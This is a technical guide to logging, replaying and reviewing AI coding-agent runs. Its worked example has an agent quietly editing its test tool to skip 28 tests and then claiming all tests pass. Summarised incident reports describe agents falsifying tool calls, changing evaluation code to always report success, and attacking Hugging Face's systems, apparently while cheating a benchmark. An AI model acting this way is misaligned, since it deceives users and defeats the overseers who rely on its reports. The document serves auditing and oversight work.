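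The cache could also keep both answers and return them in order. Bernstein's *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, part of the documentation for a program that splits a job into tasks for agents, describes this method for model calls. If a key occurs five times, the cache stores five responses. This works as long as the replay makes the same calls. But if a fork leaves out the call at step 11, the call at step 13 would receive the timeout recorded at step 11.

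Adding the hash of the tool's code to the key separates the two answers whatever the order. The hash of the whole runtime manifest would also separate them, but then a change to an unrelated tool would make every stored response unusable, so it's better to use the hashes of the tool's own code and dependencies.

Even this key fails if the repository changes. Suppose the agent had also called `run_tests` at step 8, before it corrected the date parser. That call would have used the same tool code as the call at step 11 but tested different files. *TVCACHE* (2026), which describes a cache for tool calls during agent training, gives a real example. Its agents request captions for whichever video they have loaded, so a cache keyed only on the call would return captions for the wrong video.

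*Guarded Commits* caches approval decisions and states that a cache key is sound only if everything relevant to the decision is in the key or covered by a separate check. Its key for approving a code change combines the repository, the policy version, a hash of the verifier's output and the normalised diff. By the same rule, the key for `run_tests` needs the tool's name, its arguments, hashes of its code and dependencies, and the state of the repository.

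Another of Bernstein's caches takes the opposite approach, using a key that depends only on the inputs and is meant to survive changes to the program's own code. This saves money on model calls, but it would be a poor choice for a tool that the agent can rewrite, because a key that omits the tool's code can return a wrong answer without warning. Including unnecessary information in a key causes cache misses, which stop the replay or trigger unnecessary live calls.

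### Running only part of the run live

A full replay can't test a repair to a tool, because it returns the tool's old output whatever the new code does. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) addresses this with cut-point replay. A developer marks the points where the agent calls a model or tool, or chooses a route. Chronicle records the input and output each time the agent passes one of these points. During replay, the developer chooses which points run live with new code, and Chronicle supplies the recorded output for the others.

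In one of the six incidents, a user asks for a trade worth about $1,000, but the trading tool treats the figure as 1,000 shares and sells stock worth about $190,000. The test supplies the model's recorded request and runs the tool live. It fails with the old code, because the unsafe trade goes through, and passes once the tool has a limit on the value of a trade and refuses the request.

The cut-point tests gave the right verdict on the faulty code, the repaired code and a harmless edit in all six incidents. A test that used recorded outputs everywhere failed all three versions each time, because it never ran the tool. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small automatic changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The cut-point tests caught 51. Of the rest, 110 made no difference for the recorded input, and 31 altered only details that the tests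 deliberately ignored. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through.

Recording added a median of 23 microseconds each time the agent passed a marked point, about 0.008% of an assumed 300-millisecond model call. Full replay gave identical results in all 20 repetitions. But the six agents used simulated models that always return the same response, so neither result shows how Chronicle performs with a real model provider. Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, and each agent takes only three steps.

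After the date-parsing run, a team could add a check that refuses to load a test tool that runs fewer tests than before, and use this method to test the check. The regression test would supply the agent's recorded edit at step 12, run the new check live, and confirm that it refuses to load the edited tool. This needs no model call, and the team could repeat it after every change to the harness. It couldn't show what the agent would do after the refusal, because the recorded responses come from a run in which the edit succeeded.

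When a replay changes one step, every later step that depends on it has to run live. If the team changes the date fix from step 9 but leaves `run_tests` on its recorded output, the replay will report a pass for code that nobody has tested. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that a recorded output is reliable only if it depends on nothing except the recorded input. The output of `run_tests` doesn't meet that condition because it depends on the entire repository.

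Chronicle matches recorded outputs to calls by tool name and order, so the third call to a tool gets that tool's third recorded output. If the number of calls changes, the replay stops with an error. If two calls to the same tool swap places, the number stays the same and Chronicle doesn't detect the swap.

### What to hold fixed

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, uses "replay" for a new execution under stated conditions, in other words a re-run. His protocol requires the team to specify the following before it starts:

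- the case and the prompt
- the model and where it runs
- the tool definitions
- the program that extracts the decision from the model's text
- the rule for when the agent stops
- the state of the environment

A team working with coding agents would need to add the code behind the tools, and whether the agent may change it.

The protocol separates live reruns from controlled replays. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a different result may come from the agent or from new data. In a controlled replay, the tools return frozen responses or work in a frozen environment. The agent may make a call that matches none of the frozen responses, so the team needs a rule for handling such calls. Between attempts, the team also has to reset any state that the tools can change.

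The team should record both the sampling settings it configured and those it sent to the model provider. In Khatchadourian's data, the logs listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests omitted it, so those runs used the provider's default.

He illustrates the protocol with 2,957 executions of agents that handle compliance alerts and data errors. On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in every trial for 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, which involved a negative trade price, all three trials ended in "quarantine" but only one called the tool that escalates the case to a person, a difference that comparing only the decisions would have missed.

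The decisions are also uncertain. When the program couldn't find a valid decision in the model's text, it entered a default, which for data errors was "quarantine". The logs don't distinguish these defaults from real decisions. When the decision changed between trials, the program also rewrote the logs and left the tool outputs empty, so Khatchadourian couldn't use those logs to check whether the evidence supported the agents' statements.

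### NovaFabric's replay modes

NovaFabric is an open-source recorder that saves each agent run in a folder called a capsule, which it can sign and timestamp. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, September 2026) describes four replay modes and evaluates the system. A longer report with the same short title (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, October 2026) describes five modes and changes the meanings of two of the earlier names.

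| Mode | September | October | Label in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Displays the record and executes nothing | The same | Works today |
| Mocked | Runs the program again with recorded model responses; tools run live | Also supplies recorded results from MCP tools | Works today |
| Exact | Runs everything again with the same model, data and environment | Reports whether the run meets the conditions for this; executes nothing | Works today |
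| Semantic | Runs a model, possibly a different one, and compares the meaning of its answers | Scores the recorded responses by text similarity; executes nothing | Works today |
| Intervention | Not included | Runs the program again with a chosen response replaced | Experimental |

The September evaluation used ten scenarios in which agents decide whether to release software. Mocked replay made no live model calls in any of them, but only two of the ten replays finished. Seyedkazemi Ardebili traced this to the tools, which still ran live because NovaFabric could not supply their recorded results. Replaying the model's responses alone is therefore not enough for an agent that depends on its tools.

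The October version adds recorded tool results. In September, the label for the whole replay system was "experimental". The newer label, "works today", means that the project has implemented, tested and released a feature. This is the developer's own assessment, and nobody has published a new evaluation of the October version.

By default, mocked replay in the October version stops with an error if a call has no recorded response. It also reports an error if a recorded response is left over at the end. If a new version of the harness skipped the `run_tests` call at step 13, its other calls might all still match, and only this second check would reveal the missing test run.

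Privacy settings can make replay impossible. For some kinds of tool, NovaFabric keeps only a hash of the result unless the user selects one of the two most detailed recording levels. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that a replay can't supply a result missing from the capsule. A team therefore has to decide before the run which tools it may later want to replay.

### Effects that must not happen twice

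If the original run pushed a commit, sent an email or deleted a database, a replay that repeats the call does it again. The user approved the action once, for a situation that may no longer exist. A real customer would get the email twice, and the deletion may remove data that someone has since restored. The replay should therefore return the recorded result instead of repeating the call.

Recording a run doesn't make the first execution safer. In ActiveGraph, a tool that changes an outside system still does so during the original run, and only the replay leaves that system unchanged.

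For calls that it can't answer from the record, NovaFabric decides by the kind of change the tool can make. The examples here are for a coding agent:

| Kind of change | Example | When it may run during a replay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Converting a date | Always |
| Read-only | Listing files | If the user allows reading |
| Write | Overwriting a file | If the user allows changes |
| External effect | Pushing a commit | If the user allows external effects |
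| Unknown | Any MCP call | If the user allows unknown effects |

A Python tool declares its kind in its own code, so the team should keep these labels where the agent can't edit them, as with permission rules. NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so its labels don't replace a sandbox.

Shell commands are hard to classify because one command can do almost anything. Bernstein records them but doesn't replay them, which is safe but leaves out much of a coding agent's work. A reviewer can safely rerun most commands in a disposable copy of the machine with no network access and no real passwords. Chawla and Koul likewise recommend a sandbox when the live part of a replay includes a destructive tool.

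A replay can also call the live model by accident. Bernstein's replay stops by default when it finds no stored response for a model request, but one setting makes it log a warning and call the live model instead. A team should leave such settings off during an audit, because a replay that calls the live model mixes recorded and new behaviour.

### Why a faithful replay doesn't predict the next run

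In a full replay, the model makes no decisions. Even if the agent edits `run_tests` in only 10% of live attempts at the date-parsing task, 20 replays of this run will contain 20 edits, because they all repeat the same recording. Twenty live re-runs would contain about two edits on average, with a 12% chance of none (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

Nakajima states that determinism in ActiveGraph applies to an existing log, not to running the agent. But he also calls a successful strict replay a proof that the run is reproducible, which readers could easily misunderstand. The replay proves only that the code around the model reproduces the recorded events when given the model's recorded responses.

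*PACE* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing permissions on agents' tool calls, distinguishes the two claims. Its replay checks that the system makes the same permission decisions about the model's stored proposals, and fails if any deterministic field differs. A separate mode calls the model again, and *PACE* reports those results as a non-deterministic replication. For the date-parsing run, replay could establish that the harness would again allow the edit at step 12 if the agent proposed it, but live re-runs would be needed to estimate how often the agent would propose it.

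A partial replay with a live model falls between the two. If a team uses Ye's branching design to fork the run just before step 12 and block the edit, each continuation is one sample of what the agent might do next. The agent may ask for a longer time limit in one continuation and use the shell to skip the slow tests in another, so the team needs many continuations to estimate how often each response occurs.

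## Reconstructing what the agent did

Replay tests one step at a time, so a reviewer must first work out which of the agent's steps are worth replaying. The procedure below has seven steps, each relying on the ones before it. For example, a comparison of two test runs is worthless if the log is missing the entry for a reload between them.

1. **Check that the record is complete and unaltered.** Recompute the hash chain, compare the entry count and latest hash with the witness's copy, and look for intent entries without a completion. Then compare the log with something the harness didn't write, such as the model provider's list of requests.
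2. **List the mutations.** Search for mutation entries, then separately compare the manifests stamped on successive calls. The two lists should agree.
3. **Divide the run into stretches under one manifest.** Treat results from different stretches as results from different tools until the diff shows that they are comparable.
4. **Match every file change to an action.** Each change in the recorded state hashes needs an entry that explains it. A change without one may come from the user, a background process or an action that the recorder missed.
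5. **Compare each claim with the observation behind it.** Find the latest relevant observation, check which code produced it, and check whether anything changed between the observation and the claim.
6. **Replay the doubtful steps.** A step is doubtful if a claim depends on it and its tool had changed, or if the same recorded inputs gave two different outputs.
7. **Write down what cannot be established**, and which missing record would have settled it.

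A program can do most of the first four steps if the log has the right fields. The last three need a person's judgement.

### The date-parsing run under review

The log of the date-parsing run has 71 entries (the details are again invented). The first check finds nothing wrong. The order numbers have no gap, the latest hash matches the witness's copy, and the log and the provider's bill both list 19 model requests. Entry 48 is the only mutation entry. The stamps are consistent with this, since calls up to step 12 have manifest M1 and calls from step 13 on have M2.

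Both file changes, to the date parser at step 9 and to `run_tests` at step 12, have entries that explain them. The final commit contains exactly the files in R2, the repository state after step 9, so it includes no later changes.

In its closing message, the agent claims that it fixed the date parser and that all tests pass. The evidence for both claims is the call at step 13, the last time the agent ran the tests. No file changed after that call, so its result still applies to the final commit. But the call is stamped M2, and that version of the tool selects only 212 of the 240 tests. The date-parsing test is among them, so the result supports the first claim, but it doesn't show whether the other 28 tests pass.

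To learn about the other 28, the reviewer restores the final commit in a disposable container with the recorded packages. They load the stored original of `run_tests` and confirm that its hash is `3c5a`. This version timed out at step 11, so they raise the time limit, which the harness sets, not the tool. This time the tool finishes and reports 239 passes and one failure, in a slow test that imports old invoices with two-digit years.

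The invoice test may have been failing before the agent started, so the reviewer also runs the original tool on the starting commit. The invoice test passes there. The totals are the same as before, with 239 tests passing and one failing, but the failing test is now the date-parsing test that the user wanted fixed. Someone who compared only the totals would miss the change. Slow tests can be unreliable, so the reviewer repeats the invoice test ten times on each commit. It passes every time on the starting commit and fails every time on the final one.

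The reviewer can now report that the agent fixed one test and broke another. Of the 28 skipped tests, 27 pass and one fails. The agent removed all 28 from the check at step 12, and the harness loaded the edited tool without anyone approving that version.

Why the failure went unnoticed is harder to determine. Jarmak suggests asking, for each suspect step, whether the failure could still have happened in the same way if that step had been correct and everything before it unchanged. A correct fix at step 9 would have prevented the broken invoice test, so the defect entered there. Without the edit at step 12, the tool might have kept timing out. The agent might then have asked for more time and found the broken test, or given up on the full suite. The record doesn't show which would have happened, so the reviewer should mark the question as unresolved. The agent's reason for the edit also remains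 unresolved.

### The same review with records missing

Suppose the recorder missed step 12, so the log has none of the four entries for the edit and reload. Before the call at step 13, the harness detects that the code of `run_tests` has a new hash and issues M2 with the cause "unknown". The provider's bill lists 19 requests but the log has only 18, so the first check shows that a step is missing.

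The reviewer can still open both versions of the tool, count the tests and find the broken invoice test, but can no longer establish who changed the tool or whether anyone approved the change. The missing request makes the agent the most likely to have changed it, but the user and other programs could also write to that file.

Suppose the entries are intact but the harness kept only the hash of the original tool, not its code. If entry 48 includes the diff, the reviewer can undo the change in the new code and hash the result. A hash of `3c5a` confirms that they have recovered the original exactly.

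If the diff and the test counts are missing as well, the reviewer can see that the new version skips slow tests but not whether the old one did, since the agent might have changed only a file path. The reviewer can still run all 240 tests directly with pytest and find the broken invoice test, but can't tell whether the edit narrowed the check.

The most damaging loss occurs when a mutation leaves neither an entry nor a new manifest. The call at step 13 would then be stamped M1, and its pass would seem to cover 240 tests. The only clue would be that steps 11 and 13 have the same recorded tool, arguments and repository state but different results. A busy machine could also explain the timeout at step 11, so the reviewer would have to rerun the M1 tool to find out whether the tool had changed.

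| Conclusion | Full record | Entries for step 12 missing | Old code, diff and counts missing | No entry and no new manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pass covered 212 of 240 tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it seems to cover 240 |
| The change to the tool removed the 28 tests | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The agent made the change and nobody approved it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The date fix broke the invoice test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the reviewer thinks of running all 240 tests |

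The finding in the last row matters most to the user, and a reviewer can establish it with only the repository and its tests. The log helps by giving the reviewer a reason to run those tests.

### A record for a sceptical reader

Jarmak recommends treating each question a reviewer can't answer as a defect in the record, then adding the smallest field needed to answer it. For instance, if a reviewer couldn't answer a question because a tool's old code was missing, the team would start storing every version of each tool.

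She wants a reader who doubts the conclusion to be able to find in the record which state changed, which action changed it, what later relied on that state, and which observation exposed the damage. For the broken invoice test, the edit at step 9 changed the date parser, the invoice import later relied on the parser, and the reviewer's own test run exposed the damage.

How much each log entry covers affects whether a reader can answer these questions. Jarmak's unit is one step in which an actor receives a defined input and produces an action or change that another part of the system uses. An entry that combines a plan, three tool calls, an edit and a test run is too coarse, because the reader can't tell whether the edit came before the test. Logging every token is too fine, because the reader can't see the decisions among thousands of entries.

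A log viewer that folds repeated calls together is easier to read, but it can also remove evidence. It might merge steps 11 and 13, which look like the same call, and hide that the result changed from a timeout to a pass. A missing field can also mislead, so the record should show whether the event didn't happen, the recorder failed, an older log format lacked the field, or someone withheld the value for privacy.

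Jarmak suggests starting with the twenty most recent failed runs and adding apparent successes whose verification was skipped. The date-parsing run would belong to the second group because its verification skipped 28 tests. Her evidence for keeping this kind of record is anecdotal, as she acknowledges. One organisation reported that people in its reviews had argued from opinion until it began recording decisions, inputs, retries and outcomes.

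### When the log is too long to read

One person can read 71 entries in a morning, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, left far more. The attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing, and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* reports 17,613 recorded actions over five days. At one action a minute, reading them all would take about 37 eight-hour working days. The agents averaged more than two actions a minute, so even someone reading nonstop at that speed during the attack would have kept falling further behind.

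*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of where these records came from. The company reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox and matched them to logs from its own platform. It deciphered most of the payloads (the code the agent sent). The total covers only the recovered actions, so it doesn't show how many are missing.

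Even a complete log of actions leaves some questions open. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had driven the attack. It later concluded that the agent was trying to cheat on a benchmark, but presents this as an inference.

Hugging Face used language models to read the log, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days, but it doesn't report how often the models were wrong. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. A team that plans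 to use a model for such work should check in advance that the model will accept the material.

Reading a random sample of actions is a poor way to reconstruct what the agent did. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the attackers' actions failed, so a sample would consist mainly of failed actions. A sample of 300 would have only a 1.7% chance of including any particular action, such as a tool reload. It's better to have a program list all mutations and unexplained file changes first, and then to read the actions around them closely.

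OpenAI gave outside investigators richer records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens.

To estimate how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity. Any team with two independent records can do the same check. Because the sample is small, up to about 3% of all messages could have had no match even if all 100 sampled messages had matched.

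The selection of records also affected what the investigators could see. The first set contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. A simpler search for any use of the agents' main message board later found 1,196 transcripts, and the investigators substantially revised their report. A reviewer who receives only some of the records should therefore ask how they were chosen.

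The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against 20 exact ones. The approximate times are probably good enough for an hourly activity chart, but they might not show which of two nearly simultaneous actions came first.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 in API credits on the whole investigation, or about $300 per transcript, and got over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one reader described a malicious code change without making the deception clear, a second replied that the first might have overstated the problem.

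About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators found only obvious small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsifications. They also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped them investigate, had misled them, since it was one of the models involved in the incident. They still think the investigation would have been infeasible in the six days they had without such help.

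### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark usually reports only whether a run passed, not what the agent did. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that nobody can rely on such scores without examining the logs. They collect cases from public logs and from reports by testing organisations.

Some scores were too high. On SWE-bench, agents found later versions of the code in the Git history and could copy the fix. Another agent was asked to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper and read text files instead of running the scripts. Other agents changed the evaluation code so that it always reported success, a more drastic version of the edit to `run_tests`.

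Other scores were too low. A scoring bug in one benchmark underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and installing missing Python packages raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10%. Scores can also hide dangerous behavior, because a coding agent that fails by deleting a Git branch gets the same result as one that fails because of a syntax error.

Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The errors included ambiguous customer instructions and answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. Across 13 models, the average share of tasks that an agent would solve in all five attempts was 20.8% for the full set and 40.0% for the other 25 tasks.

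These averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, which is consistent with most of those tasks being nearly impossible to pass. However, the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so the correction was likely to raise the scores. The models that helped with the search also had instructions to stop if the benchmark had marked a run as a success, so this method can't find undeserved passes and would have missed the date-parsing run.

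Agents with similar scores also behaved differently in the logs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally reliable on the sound tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the airline's policy when the customer pressed it.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that better benchmarks would make log analysis unnecessary. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. In the date-parsing run, keeping a copy of the test tool that the agent couldn't edit would have fixed the problem with less work than reading logs, but the team would have had to anticipate it.

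Another objection is that only outcomes matter, so an unforeseen shortcut is still a success. The reply is that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, which is persuasive for coding agents. Even if all 28 skipped tests would have passed, an agent that skips slow tests would probably miss a failure eventually.

The hardest objection to answer is that models have to read long logs, which is expensive, and someone then has to evaluate how well they read them. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a specified behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. They also argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. Both points are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure either, and its test of model readers gives mixed results.

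### How often model readers are wrong

In that test, two models searched τ-Bench Airline for flawed tasks. Kirgis and colleagues compared the models' answers with their own manual review. They did the same with the answers of an Amazon team that had checked the benchmark by hand.

| Reader | Tasks flagged | Correct flags | Flawed tasks missed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 1 |
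| Amazon's team | 24 | 20 | 5 |

The models missed very little but raised many false alarms. Requiring them to agree would not have removed the problem, because both flagged the same 29 tasks and only 25 tasks were flawed, so at least four of their shared flags were wrong. The manual review isn't a perfect standard either, since Amazon reached different answers.

False alarms matter more when problems are rare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 9 of the 25 sound tasks, or 36%. Suppose 10 of a team's 1,000 session logs contain a harmful tool change, and a model checks the logs with the same error rates. It would flag about 366 logs to find nearly all 10. The team would have almost two-thirds fewer logs to read, but about 356 of the flagged logs would be harmless. If the logs have manifests, a simple program can list every session in which a test tool changed, and the team needs a model only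 to help judge the changes.

Finding the exact step where a run went wrong is harder than flagging the run. Jarmak cites a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the decisive step in 14.2%. Ma and colleagues (2025) identified the decisive step in 36.2% of failures on the same family of benchmarks. In a test by Deshpande and colleagues (2025), the best model correctly located the problems in 11% of 148 annotated logs. Newer models may do better than these 2025 results, but the errors in the Hugging Face investigation show that the problem persists.

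Jarmak proposes separating triage from the final judgment. A model can rank logs and flag possibly suspicious steps, but a named person should sign any conclusion that changes a repair, a reported result or who is held responsible. The record should keep the model's suggestion separate from that person's decision.

How many errors a team can tolerate depends on what it wants to know. To find rare, serious incidents, Kirgis and colleagues advise keeping misses low and having people check every alarm. To estimate how often agents skip tests, a team needs to know the rates of both misses and false alarms. It should measure these by comparing the model's labels with human labels on logs that it didn't use to write the model's instructions.

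### Tests a team can run on its own agent

Before it needs a review, a team can test whether its records would support one. There doesn't seem to be a published set of tests for this, but the date-parsing example suggests several. In each, one person changes or damages something, and a reviewer who doesn't know what they did works only from the record.

The most useful test is to secretly change a tool during a run. While the agent works, a person uses another program to edit `run_tests` so that it skips some tests. The agent's log then contains no request for the change. The reviewer has to name the tool, the first call affected and how many tests the last pass was based on. The team should do this in five of ten runs, chosen at random. If they changed every run, a reviewer who suspects every run would score perfectly. With five changed, a reviewer who knows the number still has only a 1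 in 252 chance of guessing which runs they are.

The other tests each target one part of the record.

| What the person does | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Makes pytest skip tests through its configuration file and leaves `run_tests` alone | The next call has a new manifest with a different dependency hash |
| Reloads the tool while a long test run is in progress | The running call keeps its old stamp, and the next call gets the new one |
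| Edits the tool, lets the agent call it, then restores the original | The reviewer finds both changes, although the files at the start and end are identical |
| Deletes a mutation entry from a copy of the log and recomputes the later hashes | The comparison with the witness fails |
| Deletes the stored code of the old tool | The review software reports missing content and doesn't show an empty diff |
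| Turns off the recorder for one step | The reviewer notices that the provider's list has an extra request |

If a model does the first reading, the team can mix the planted cases with ordinary logs and count the model's misses and false alarms. The team should repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

A short run of successes is weak evidence here, as it is in an agent's record of tool edits. If reviewers find 20 of 20 planted mutations, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Finding 60 of 60 would lower that limit to about 5%.
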